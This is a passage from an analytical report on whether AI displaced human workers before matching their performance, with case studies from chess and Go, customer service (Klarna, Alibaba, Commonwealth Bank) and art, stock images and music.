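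In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards writes that Hans Berliner won the fifth world correspondence championship with 12 more wins than losses, while Edwards won the 32nd with two more. One of Edwards's wins came from a clerical error. Strong events now regularly end without a win. In the US Chess forum discussion *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, one member recalled a tournament with 54 draws and one decisive game.

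People could still improve on engines' play for years after engines could beat the world champion. In 2017 Edwards beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new move he had found himself and confirmed by computer. Engines had missed it because it seemed at first to lose a piece. The neural-network engines that followed removed most of these opportunities. Edwards thinks people's main remaining hope is slow manoeuvring in positions with a fixed structure. He tried this for 37 moves in one game of the final before settling for a draw.

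Correspondence players still enter tournaments, but machines have taken away most of the influence a person once had on the result. Players seldom compete for significant money, so this has changed the purpose of the role more than their income.

### Go after AlphaGo

The East Asian board game Go went through the same change later and much faster. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean with many international titles, 4–1. The next year it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0. Programs that anyone could download were soon stronger than the professionals too.

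Lee retired in 2019 and said even the best player in the world now faced an opponent nobody could beat. Few others followed him. Professional tournaments continued in South Korea, China and Japan, and in 2022 Shin Jin-seo set a South Korean record for prize money in a year, with more than 1.4 billion won (about $1.1 million). That was slightly more than Lee won in 2014, but slightly less after adjusting for inflation.

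Go had no boom like the one in chess, and its following in Japan was shrinking long before AlphaGo. Professional Go therefore survived a machine's victory without a surge of new fans. This is a limited check, because sponsors and national Go associations pay for many tournaments and may keep doing so for years after public interest fades. One player's record is also weak evidence of what ordinary professionals earn.

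### What the human premium protects

Competitors kept their role because spectators want to watch people compete. In 2018 Chess.com streamed engine games nonstop for a month, free on Twitch, and the engines played far better than any human. The chess world's attention still went to Carlsen's title match that November. Price, availability and playing strength cannot explain that choice.

The treatment of cheats suggests that spectators prefer human games for reasons beyond engine games being hard to follow, so a more entertaining machine might not win them over. In 2015 officials caught the Georgian champion, Gaioz Nigalidze, with a phone hidden in a toilet cubicle, and he received a three-year ban. A player who secretly copies an engine plays better moves, yet spectators and organisers value the game less once they find out. Banning engines during play protects the human contest that audiences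 pay to watch.

Anicker distinguishes work in which people value human participation for its own sake from work in which they value what it produces. Radiology is the second kind, since patients want an accurate diagnosis and have little reason to care how hard it was to reach. Chess contains both kinds of work. The value people place on human participation protects competitors and, in part, commentators, because viewers enjoy the company of a person who reacts to the game. It gave little protection to practice opponents or to the calculations done by seconds, the assistants who help players prepare, because the buyer wanted a game or an answer.

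The premium on human contests does not guarantee many jobs, even for competitors. One broadcast can serve millions of viewers, so a few famous players can satisfy most of the demand, and a strong grandmaster outside the elite may have to teach or stream to earn a living.

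## Customer service: early replacement and partial reversal

Chess viewers choose what they watch, so their preference for human players protects those players from replacement. A customer who phones a bank has no such choice, because the company decides who answers. If cheap machines replace people anywhere before matching their performance, they should do so in customer service.

### Phone menus and scripted chatbots

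Phone menus spread through large companies in the 1980s and 1990s and took over two parts of a customer service agent's work, sending callers to the right team based on what they wanted and handling simple requests, such as an account balance. Scripted chatbots later did the same in text by matching messages to a list of known requests and following a fixed decision tree. Because neither could hold a conversation, both were much worse than people at solving problems. Companies bought them anyway, which is why phone menus are a standard example of so-so automation.

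Many customers tried to avoid automated phone menus. In 2005 Paul English, a co-founder of the travel site Kayak, published a list of the keys callers could press to get past big companies' menus and reach a person. The list grew into the website GetHuman. Many customers still disliked automated service in December 2023, when the research and advisory firm Gartner surveyed 5,728 of them and 64% said they would rather companies did not use AI in customer service. The survey measured stated preferences, and few of those customers are likely to have changed banks over the issue.

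How much worse the service became depends on the system and the request. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, cite earlier research in which speech-recognition phone systems reduced complaints in some cases, but more people demanded a human and outcomes got worse when the systems misheard callers. A scripted bot can do well on the requests it covers. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes one that covered 29 kinds of request and finished 63.3% of its conversations without a person, with an average customer rating of 4.45.

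Phone menus and scripted bots reduced the time staff spent on each enquiry, but the United States still had about 2.8 million customer service representatives in 2024. There would probably have been more without automation, but automation also made enquiries cheaper to handle, which may have led companies to offer more support. No good estimate separates the two effects.

### Klarna's first month

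Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the most closely watched case of AI replacing service staff. On 27 February 2024 it published results from the first month of an assistant built with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Klarna* lists them:

- The assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats.
- Customers finished in under two minutes, compared with 11 before.
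- Satisfaction scores were level with those of human agents, and repeat enquiries fell by 25%.
- The assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and would add an estimated $40 million to profit in 2024.

Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, explained the figures in an interview, CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*. Klarna bought all its service agents' time from outsourcing companies, so it had not dismissed 700 people. It had needed 3,000 agents on average and now needed "a little more than 2,000". That fall is closer to 1,000 than to 700, and Siemiatkowski did not explain the difference. The $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for the outsourcing companies and what it now expected to pay them. This works out at about $57,000 for each of the 700 agents, which must include the companies' overheads and profit as well as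 pay.

The assistant seems to have taken mostly easy work, since it handled two thirds of the chats but replaced about 23% of the agents. To match it, each of the 700 agents would have had to handle almost 3,300 chats a month, or more than 150 every working day. At 11 minutes a chat, that is over 28 hours of work a day. Either agents had been handling about four chats at once, or many of the 2.3 million chats would have taken a person little time. Agents probably also answered calls and emails, which the assistant did not.

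Klarna's claim of equal satisfaction may also be skewed by the kinds of questions the assistant handled. A customer asking when a payment is due is easier to please than one disputing a debt, so the assistant's scores would be inflated if it got more of the easier questions. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar customers to the assistant or to people, but Klarna published no such test.

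Siemiatkowski also told CBS News that the assistant's mistakes had to be rarer and less severe than people's. Klarna therefore believed it had waited for parity. Judged by Klarna's own figures, the case fits the parity view. It counts against that view only if the figures missed a real loss of quality.

### What Klarna reversed

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski conceded to Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight in organising its customer service, and that the result was lower quality. Klarna began testing a new kind of human support, in which people would work remotely and log on when they wanted, much as Uber drivers do. It hoped to recruit students, people in rural areas and keen users of Klarna.

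Many commentators took this as proof that AI had failed and that Klarna was hiring its agents back, but the pilot started with two people. According to City AM's *Klarna's AI push takes centre stage ahead of IPO*, Klarna called them an addition, not a rehire. It said that it had always kept human support and that the assistant still did the work of 700 agents. Klarna was preparing to sell shares and had a strong incentive to play down a retreat, so its financial accounts are better evidence than its public statements.

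| Period | Klarna's customer service and operations costs | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $287 million | |
| 2023 | $240 million | −16% |
| 2024 | $203 million | −15% |
| 2025 | $206 million | +1% |
| First half of 2026 | $112 million | +10% |

Fintech Takes, an industry newsletter, took the first three figures from Klarna's 2025 share prospectus. The 2025 figure is the sum of the four quarters Klarna reported separately, and the last figure comes from Klarna's *Unaudited Interim Condensed Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026).

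Costs fell by $47 million in 2023, before the assistant existed, and by $37 million in 2024, its first year. Fintech Takes infers that generative AI may have contributed less than Klarna suggests. That is reasonable, but Klarna's agents already had an AI helper before the launch, so AI may explain some of the 2023 fall too. Purchases through Klarna also grew by 27% between 2022 and 2024, so costs might otherwise have risen.

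Klarna's service costs stopped falling in 2025, but its business kept growing. In the last quarter of 2025, purchases rose by 32% and service costs by 10%, or by 23% and 2% excluding currency movements, according to Klarna's *Form 6-K* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, service costs were $58 million, 14% more than a year before, while purchases grew by 18% and customers by 8% (Klarna, 2026). Service costs therefore fell by about 4% per dollar of purchases and rose by about 5% per customer. That would fit a company that kept its automation and put some money back into human support. The evidence is weak, though, because the reported service costs include other operations and exchange rates may explain part of the increase.

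Klarna has kept using the assistant for customer service. According to CXM (2025), a trade publication, Siemiatkowski said in November 2025 that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million. That is 22% more work than in February 2024, but the business grew at least as fast, so the assistant's share of the work may have hardly changed. On 17 November 2026 Klarna gave a small group of customers a broader assistant that also helps with shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group of Early Users*.

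Klarna stopped neglecting human support for the customers who still needed it. But it kept using AI for routine enquiries, and there is no sign that it rebuilt the outsourced workforce of 3,000.

Discussions of Klarna often cite the size of its own staff instead, which never included the agents the assistant replaced, because they worked for suppliers. Banking Dive reports that Klarna had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022 and 3,422 at the end of 2024, and by the end of 2025 Klarna put the fall since 2022 at 49%. Klarna credits AI with much of the fall, but it also laid off about 800 people in 2022, none of them service agents, after investors turned against companies that were losing money. It then stopped hiring in late 2023 and let its staff shrink as people left.

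### Salesforce and Commonwealth Bank

Two other companies made cuts in 2025, with opposite results. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the American software company Salesforce, said in a podcast interview released around the start of September that AI agents had allowed him to reduce support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. These agents are software that carries out tasks for customers as well as answering their questions. Salesforce sells such software, so the announcement also promoted its own product. The company said that it had stopped replacing support engineers who left and had moved hundreds of others to different teams. Those transfers account for only part of the reduction of about 4,000, and Salesforce did not publish a breakdown of the rest.

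Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The finance workers' union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank admitted that it had misjudged how many people it needed, apologised, and let the staff keep their jobs.

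The bank's own figure of two thousand calls a week should have raised doubts, because it amounts to about nine calls a day for each of the 45 workers, far fewer than a call-centre worker normally answers. The bank misjudged how much work the bot removed, so the episode provides little evidence about how well the bot answered the calls it took.

### AI as a helper for human agents

AI can reduce the need for agents without speaking to customers itself. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a software company that began introducing an AI assistant in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The assistant read each chat live and suggested replies, which the agent could use, change or ignore. Because the company introduced it in stages, the researchers could compare agents with and without it over the same months.

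Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Beginners and weaker agents resolved about 30% more, and the quality of their work improved. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant was trained on the best agents' conversations, so it passed on what they knew, and *AI and jobs* describes novices becoming more like top performers. Keegan, in *Finally, hard data on a real-world AI business use case*, highlights that customers were also angry less often.

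If the number of enquiries stays the same, a company whose agents each resolve 15% more needs about 13% fewer agents. The assistant was nowhere near able to do the job alone, so this is potential displacement long before parity. The researchers measured output per agent but not how many agents the company went on to hire, and a company could also use the extra time to answer faster.

Within seven months, Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, went from testing AI that helped its customer service agents to testing AI that replaced them in some chats. From 23 January to 19 February 2024 it tested an AI assistant with 5,940 human agents who had less than a year's experience and handled about 2.56 million chats, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026). It gave the assistant to every agent on 20 February. In August it tested software that ran some chats itself.

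### AI agents against human agents

Alibaba's August 2024 test is the best direct evidence on how service quality changes when AI takes over a conversation. Wang and colleagues studied 647 workers on Taobao, Alibaba's main marketplace, whom the company randomly assigned to two groups. In one group, the AI handled standard chats while workers watched and could take over, and the workers handled all other chats themselves. The other group handled all chats without the AI. The test ran from 15 to 31 August, and the workers handled 680,676 chats over the whole month.

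The AI shortened standard chats and had little effect on how many customers came back with the same problem within seven days, a rough sign that it resolved problems about as often as people did. But customers gave those chats substantially lower ratings. They may dislike dealing with a machine, or the AI may have been blunt or repetitive in ways that a better one would not be. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, and only about 17% of customers left a rating.

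Human supervisors usually kept the quality up when the AI passed them a problem that was too hard for it. They often failed to recover the conversation when software detected that the customer was already frustrated and called them in. In these chats they sent fewer messages and did less to look for a solution. They did better when they stepped in on their own initiative, before the customer had lost patience. They also seem to have received a flat fee for standard chats, without the quality bonus they could earn on others, which would have given them less reason to try hard with an angry customer.

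The AI clearly helped quality in one way, which was that workers who had it switched less often between chats and paid more attention to the harder ones. Across both kinds of chat, service got faster and its quality did not change much.

The result is limited because fewer than 10% of Taobao's chats were standard enough for the AI and the system dates from mid-2024. Still, Alibaba gave the AI to all its workers on 1 September, the day after the test ended. It can hardly have studied the ratings by then, so it had probably already decided that faster service was worth having unless something went badly wrong.

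Newer systems handle more of the work. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* reports an eight-day test in which a company randomly assigned customers to either the scripted bot, which handled 29 kinds of request, or a new AI agent. The agent finished 80.8% of conversations without a person, compared with 63.3% for the bot, and human staff spent 30% less time per customer. The average rating was slightly lower, at 4.38 compared with 4.45. Customers asked the agent for a person in 11.7% of conversations, about as often as they asked the bot.

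In the test, staff time averaged over all conversations also fell, but only by about a third. If every conversation that the software could not finish went to a person, the number reaching people fell by almost half, so those conversations must have taken staff roughly a quarter longer on average. Software takes the quick cases first, so the share of conversations it finishes overstates how much human work it replaces.

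*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) compares five AI agents with expert human agents at a single company. The measure is net promoter score, the share of customers who would strongly recommend the service minus the share who would not. Four scored within about 1 to 10 points of the experts. The fifth, which helps customers with overdue loans agree on a repayment plan, was 23.6 points behind, even after a redesign had raised its score by 40 points. All five were serving real customers. Average human agents might have scored closer to the AI than the experts did.

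Lenders have met a similar problem in debt collection. One lender in China used only AI callers for overdue debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) and passed larger debts to people within six days. For a random sample of the larger debts, it also varied whether a person or an AI made the first calls, which allowed a fair comparison. According to a summary on AI Directory, a website that lists AI products, the AI could understand speech and answer questions, but it was noticeably worse than people at persuading borrowers to pay and may have harmed their later repayments. The lender thus used a worse caller where little money was at stake.

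*Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, a field experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas, also found that results depend on the conversation. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, having AI draft replies for human agents improved speed and customers' mood in some chats, but worked badly when the company had already let the customer down. Harvard's D3 Institute advises companies to use AI where it helps most, such as in persuading customers not to leave.

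People are not always better than AI at live conversation. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to interviews with AI voice agents or human recruiters. Human recruiters then made the hiring decisions, and applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. Interviewing an applicant is much easier than calming a customer who has waited a week for a refund, because the questions are known in advance and the applicant wants to cooperate.

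*Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes how a company might choose between AI and human sales staff. The planned study compares Javo, an AI sales agent that tells visitors it is an AI, with the people who answer live chat on 20 shopping and travel sites. The AI passes if the results rule out a rate of turning conversations into sales that is 10% or more below the human rate. The paper justifies this margin by arguing that a site would accept a modest loss of sales if the AI cost a small fraction as much as human staff. The test therefore applied the cost-and-availability view before any results were known, although the 10% figure is the researchers' guess at what sites would tolerate.

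### What service managers report

Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 customer service managers around the world in September and October 2025. Only 20% had reduced their number of agents because of AI, while 55% had kept staffing stable and were handling more customers. The survey also found that 42% of organisations were hiring for new jobs, such as designing conversations for chatbots. Gartner (2026) later reported that 31% had made AI-related layoffs or planned to make them by the end of March 2027, and that 85% were adding new tasks to agents' jobs.

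The same release reported that 63% were reducing front-line staff through attrition, which means not replacing people who leave. That is hard to reconcile with the 20% from the same survey. Some managers probably counted reductions that had barely begun or that they did not attribute to AI. The 20% therefore probably understates how many companies were shrinking their teams.

Gartner (2026) predicted in February that by 2027 half of the companies that had blamed AI for staff cuts would hire people to do similar work under different job titles. It reasoned that AI was not mature enough to replace people's expertise and judgment, and that the wider economy had caused most of the recent cuts. Gartner had also forecast that half of the organisations planning big AI-driven cuts would drop those plans.

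The rehiring forecast could come true with little rehiring, since a company that cut 500 people and hired back 20 would count toward it. If a fifth of companies have cut staff and half of those rehire, only one in ten companies will have done both. Gartner has not published the reasoning behind the 50% figure, and it sells advice to the managers whose departments are at stake. The forecast suggests that some companies cut too far, as Commonwealth Bank did, but it is not evidence that most replacement will be reversed.

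### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

Layoffs are only a small part of displacement in customer service. Call centres lose staff quickly, so a company can cut its workforce within a year or two by not hiring. The 55% of managers who serve more customers with the same staff may also have displaced people, because some would have hired more without AI. Klarna's accounts for late 2025 show the same pattern, with purchases growing much faster than service costs.

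Outsourcing hides more job losses. When Klarna needed fewer agents, its suppliers had to move them to other clients or let them go, and Klarna reported no layoffs. Many service agents for American and European companies work in countries such as the Philippines and India, so their lost jobs would not appear in American or European employment figures. Taobao's workers are independent and receive a fee for each chat, so if AI handles some of the chats, they earn less without anyone losing a job.

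The first people to lose out are probably those whom companies would have hired next. US payroll records show that the number of customer service workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen since late 2022, while the number of older ones has kept growing.

### Easy and hard queries

There is no single date when AI matches people at customer service, because human agents handle both questions that a web page could answer and disputes that need judgment and patience. The most useful test is to compare AI with people on each kind of query and then look at what the company did next.

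| Kind of query | How AI compared with people | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chats at Taobao, 2024 | Similar rate of repeat contacts, much lower ratings | Gave the AI to all workers |
| Four kinds of support at the company with 100 million users | About 1 to 10 points behind experts | Used the AI with customers |
| Help with overdue loans at the same company | 23.6 points behind experts | Used the AI with customers |
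| Collecting small debts by phone | Worse | Left the debts to AI |
| Collecting larger debts by phone | Worse | Passed the debts to people within six days |

The rows of the table fit badly with a parity explanation, in which AI took the easy queries because it had matched people on them and people kept the hard ones because it had not. Taobao's chats were the easiest, yet customers rated the AI well below people. The debt collector used AI to call about small sums even though it was a worse caller than people. The company with 100 million users kept its AI in the hardest area, where the gap between AI and people was widest, although its AI agents may pass some customers to people. Klarna's first-month figures do fit the parity explanation.

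The cost-and-availability view explains these choices better, because in most of them the company saved money at once while customers bore the loss of quality. The exception is debt collection, where a worse caller costs the lender money directly, and the lender kept people for the larger debts. Klarna's partial retreat also fits this view, because some of the harm to customers also hurt the company, and it spent more on people for the queries where that was most likely.

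Parity still matters for how far replacement goes. For decades, scripted systems could handle only the simplest requests, and the share of conversations that software finishes rose only when the software improved. AI took over routine work before it matched human agents across the whole job, so a forecaster who waited for full parity would have missed that loss. Extrapolating from Klarna's first month would have suggested that its human agents would disappear, but in 2026 the company was spending more on customer service than the year before.

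## Art: illustration, stock images and music

Most buyers of pictures and music can choose between human and AI work, whereas Klarna's customers could not choose whether a person or a machine answered them. These buyers want different things. A blogger may need any decent photograph of a petrol pump by the afternoon, while a collector wants a painting by a particular painter.

Cheap AI pictures became available in the second half of 2022. The image generator Midjourney came out in July, according to *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026). On 3 October, NovelAI added a generator that was unusually good at the style of Japanese comics and animation, for as little as $10 a month. Suno, which turns a written request into a song, followed in 2023. Whether AI displaced artists before it reached parity depends on how its pictures and songs compared with professional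 work in those years.

### Blind tests of pictures

In autumn 2024 more than 11,000 people took an online test in which they tried to tell which of 50 pictures were made by AI. There were 26 AI pictures and 24 by people, including Gauguin and Basquiat. Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* reports a median score of 60%, against 50% for guessing. The organiser chose the best AI submissions and rejected any with garbled text or misshapen hands, so the test shows how good AI pictures can be but is weak evidence about the average one.

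The organiser also asked people to name their favourite picture. The two most popular were by AI, as were six of the top ten. This may partly reflect a taste for Impressionism, because most of the popular AI pictures were in that style and the test included only one human Impressionist painting. Without the Impressionist pictures, human works took the top two places and AI took four of the top ten. With or without them, the best AI pictures appealed to ordinary viewers about as much as admired human works did. AI may have reached that point before this test.

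Professional artists judged 66% of the pictures correctly, and those who also hated AI art scored 68%. Five people got 49 of the 50 right. Artists see flaws that most viewers miss. A digital artist who tried an early version of the test, for example, objected to an AI picture of a ruined gateway because its ornaments resembled nothing and discs that should have matched differed in size and colour.

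Tests of whether people can tell AI images from photographs have given different results. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people were right only 54% of the time about Midjourney images and real photographs. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people were right 85% of the time about portraits from two newer generators. Pavão deliberately picked difficult examples, which probably explains much of the gap. Those examples are closer to what a buyer sees, because someone who makes pictures with AI can generate dozens and keep the best.

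### Blind tests of poems and songs

Readers seem to like AI poems at least as much as human ones. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery in which 230 people rated ten poems, five of them by AI, without being told who wrote them, and then guessed who wrote each one. The readers rated the AI poems higher. In the original research, readers also judged AI poems to be human more often than they did poems by famous poets.

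By mid-2024, listeners in blind comparisons preferred some AI music to some human work. In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025) played pairs of clips to about 2,500 people and collected 7,800 choices between them. Two versions of Suno and one of Udio did better than tracks by independent musicians. The human tracks were not by famous artists, and the clips were ten-second instrumentals, too short to show whether a whole piece is coherent.

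*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) paired longer songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit with songs by independent musicians. When the 308 listeners who passed the attention checks named one song in a random pair as the AI's, they were right 53% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the two songs were similar, they were right 66% of the time. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better than those who had not.

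The best-known figure on AI music exaggerates how hard it is to tell from human music. Deezer, a French music streaming service, commissioned a survey of 9,000 people in 2025 and announced that 97% could not tell the two apart. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) repeats this figure. Participants heard two AI songs and one human song, and according to a Verge article, they failed if they misjudged any of the three. Someone who tossed a coin for each song would pass one time in eight. Only 3% passed, which suggests that at least one of the songs was misleading or that many people declined to guess.

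### Pictures and music made to order

People who commission art want a particular scene, character or mood, and in late 2022 AI could not reliably follow instructions that any professional illustrator could. In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet that within three years AI would be able to draw five precisely described scenes. He declared victory that September with pictures from Google's Imagen, but a team of professional image raters judged that the AI had failed, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. The judge of the bet agreed in mid-2025 that AI had succeeded. The scenes tested only whether AI drew the right things, and a paying client would set a higher standard.

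MIT Media Lab's *What Listeners Feel vs. What They Say* compares calming or energising tracks made from the same briefs by Suno, an AI music generator, and by composers at Myndstream, a company that makes music for wellness. The 152 listeners often preferred the AI tracks, but the human ones were better at producing the intended mood, which is what clients for this kind of music pay for. Myndstream funded the research and employs one of the two researchers, so the result needs an independent check.

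### Freelance commissions

Demand for freelance illustrators was falling while AI still failed such tests. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) compared job posts on a large freelance platform before and after the new image generators appeared. Posts for image creation fell by 17% relative to posts for manual-intensive work, which AI could do little to replace. The study also found that with fewer jobs on offer, freelancers competed harder for each one, as they did in writing and coding.

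A slump that affected only visual work could have produced the same gap. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* mentions the crisis in the games industry as another possible cause, and smaller advertising budgets would have had the same effect. The Decoder also dates the start of the decline to June 2022, a month before Midjourney's release and four months before NovelAI's generator, so AI can hardly explain the first weeks.

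In the Society of Authors' January 2024 survey, 26% of the illustrators who replied said they had already lost work because of generative AI. One of the freelance studies that *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) reviews found that people in occupations exposed to AI lost both employment and earnings.

Evidence from a Chinese platform for commissioned art is less gloomy. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) compared anime-style commissions with other kinds after a model that draws in the anime style leaked. Average prices fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%. These figures cannot all cover the same orders, because a 64% price cut with 121% more orders would reduce revenue by about 20%. They probably average over sellers or types of work in different ways. If revenue did rise, the illustrators gained as a group,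 and those already on the platform kept most of the market. Each commission still paid far less, so an illustrator who did not use AI to work faster would have lost income.

### Illustrators on Pixiv

Pixiv is the largest site for sharing anime and manga art, with more than 100 million registered users. Its artists show their work for free and earn money from subscriptions and paid requests. Kim, Jin and Lee used the launch of NovelAI's image generator to study how AI affected artists who did not use it, and compared illustrators with comic artists. The generator could produce a good single picture but could not keep a character's hair and clothes the same from one panel to the next. In November 2022, a month after the launch, AI accounted for about 22% of new illustrations and 4% of new comics.

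Illustrators posted 10.1% fewer works than they would have if their output had followed the same trend as comic artists' output. The drop was 14.3% among those who linked to a commercial page, such as a paid subscription, and it was especially large among the 1% who posted most. Fewer than 0.5% of the artists already on the site adopted AI as a main tool, so the competition came mostly from newcomers.

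Artists might have posted less as a protest, or because they feared that AI companies would train on their work. Two results suggest that competition also contributed. Viewers bookmarked each illustration less often after the launch, and illustrators who mainly drew characters from a series that attracted many AI pictures cut back more than those whose subjects attracted fewer. The most exposed illustrators avoided the tags that AI pictures used most and began to draw characters from more series.

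Uploads are an imperfect measure of income, and nobody ran a blind test in 2022 comparing NovelAI's pictures with those of Pixiv's illustrators. NovelAI may already have matched the site's many amateurs. It was not good enough for comics, and comic artists lost much less. The AI did harm on single pictures, where its quality was acceptable, well before it could do a professional's whole job.

### A stock-image site that admitted AI

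Stock-image sites sell ready-made pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists. In December 2022 one of the largest announced that it would accept AI images if artists labelled them, and it began accepting them about six months later. For legal reasons it did not accept AI images that feature real brands. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, treated 1,841 search terms as small separate markets, with 395 brand names such as Starbucks as the comparison group. Their data covered 3.3 million images by about 62,000 artists.

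In May 2026, Goldberg presented newer estimates of the change relative to the brand markets. The Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026) summarises them.

| Measure | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Quality score | +10% | +2% |

Suppose a market would have sold 100 images without AI. On these estimates it sold 182, of which 72 were human and 110 were AI. The AI images replaced about 28 human sales and added 82 new ones, so roughly three-quarters of AI sales were new use. This calculation is rough because the estimates average over many small markets. The fall in human sales is better established than the growth in total sales, because the paper's 2025 version estimated a similar fall, about 32%, but growth of only 39%.

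The number of artists who uploaded human-made images fell by about as much as those images' sales. The images' quality score rose slightly, which suggests that weaker artists stopped. Some of them may have switched to AI instead of leaving the trade. Artists cut their uploads by about 11% in the months between the announcement and the first AI images, before buyers could have switched. They may have expected to lose to AI, or spent the time learning to use it.

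The site charges the same for every image, so AI saved money for sellers but not for buyers. Sellers could type a description instead of travelling to a location and hiring a model, so they offered far more pictures. Sales grew most in small, specialised markets where buyers previously had little choice. Human artists kept more of the market for pictures of people, perhaps because the site requires a signed release from anyone shown.

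The parity view can explain part of this. The quality score comes from software that Goldberg and Lam trained on data from before AI arrived to predict which images would sell, and the AI images scored higher than the human ones. But the score was based only on how an image looked and predicted sales only moderately well, so it cannot establish that AI matched professional photographers in 2023. Blind tests of stock images would be better evidence.

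### What a label does to the same work

People like a work less when they think AI made it. Chen and colleagues summarise experiments in which researchers showed people the same paintings with different labels. An AI label lowered ratings of beauty, profundity and worth, even when participants said they could not tell the works apart. In another experiment, people rated an image without knowing its origin, then lowered their rating when they learned that AI had made it.

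Music gives the same result. Wu and Holmes played listeners eight pieces, four by people and four by the AI program AIVA, and labeled each one as human or AI. Listeners imagined fewer and less engaging stories when a piece was labeled as AI, even if a person had composed it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), the paper behind the Myndstream experiment, cites an earlier study by Zenieris in which listeners who didn't know the songs' origin preferred the AI ones 66.7% of the time, while those who knew rated the human ones 80% higher.

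A preference for human-made art in ratings protects artists only if buyers know which works are human-made. In the test with 50 pictures, people judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. Many people who disliked AI art therefore chose an AI picture as their favourite and thought a person had made it. Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether liking a picture makes people think a human made it, or the reverse.

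Sales on the stock-image site are better evidence than ratings of how much people value human work, because buyers were spending money and could see the AI label before they chose. By the calculation above, AI images made up more than half of sales at the same price, which would be unlikely if buyers placed a large premium on human work. Most of these buyers were businesses that wanted an illustration for an article or advertisement. They had little personal attachment to the maker, and their readers might never learn how the image was made.

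A company could still lose sales by using AI if its customers object to it. Makridis argues in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* that if audiences value human work, reliable proof of origin becomes worth money. Researchers could run a consumer version of the stock-image test by selling the same print or song with different labels about its origin and recording what people paid.

### Music: half the uploads and little of the listening

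Deezer has counted AI songs since early 2025, and the gap between the two shares it publishes has grown large. The figures here come from Deezer's announcements, as reported in Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025), Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*, Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* and Wendel.

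| Date | AI songs uploaded per day | Share of uploads | Share of listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | | |
| November 2025 | Over 50,000 | 34% | About 0.5% |
| January 2026 | About 60,000 | 39% | |
| April 2026 | Over 2 million a month | 44% | 1–3% |
| July 2026 | | 50% | |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

Deezer found that up to 85% of the few streams AI songs received in 2025 were fraudulent, generally because uploaders use bots to play their own songs and collect royalties. If that rate still holds, real people's listening to AI songs makes up about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Deezer does not pay royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent, so AI songs take little money from musicians on its service.

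Deezer has labelled AI music since June 2025 and keeps it out of automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. This lowers the figure, because a listener will rarely come across an AI song by accident. Other services may differ. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI song in their playlists. Yet 74% of streaming users in the survey believed their playlists had none. One song in a library of hundreds is a tiny share, so the 57% figure shows that AI music is widespread but not that people listen to it much. Deezer also sells its detection software to other companies, which gives it a reason to stress how many AI songs go unnoticed.

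Interest in AI music seems to be falling as supply grows. A survey by the entertainment data company Luminate found that listeners became less keen on it between May and November 2025, and that the decline came from people who had been positive about it, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). In Deezer's November 2026 survey, 61% of streaming users said they would try fully AI-generated music out of curiosity, down five points from a year earlier, and 41% wanted to filter it out.

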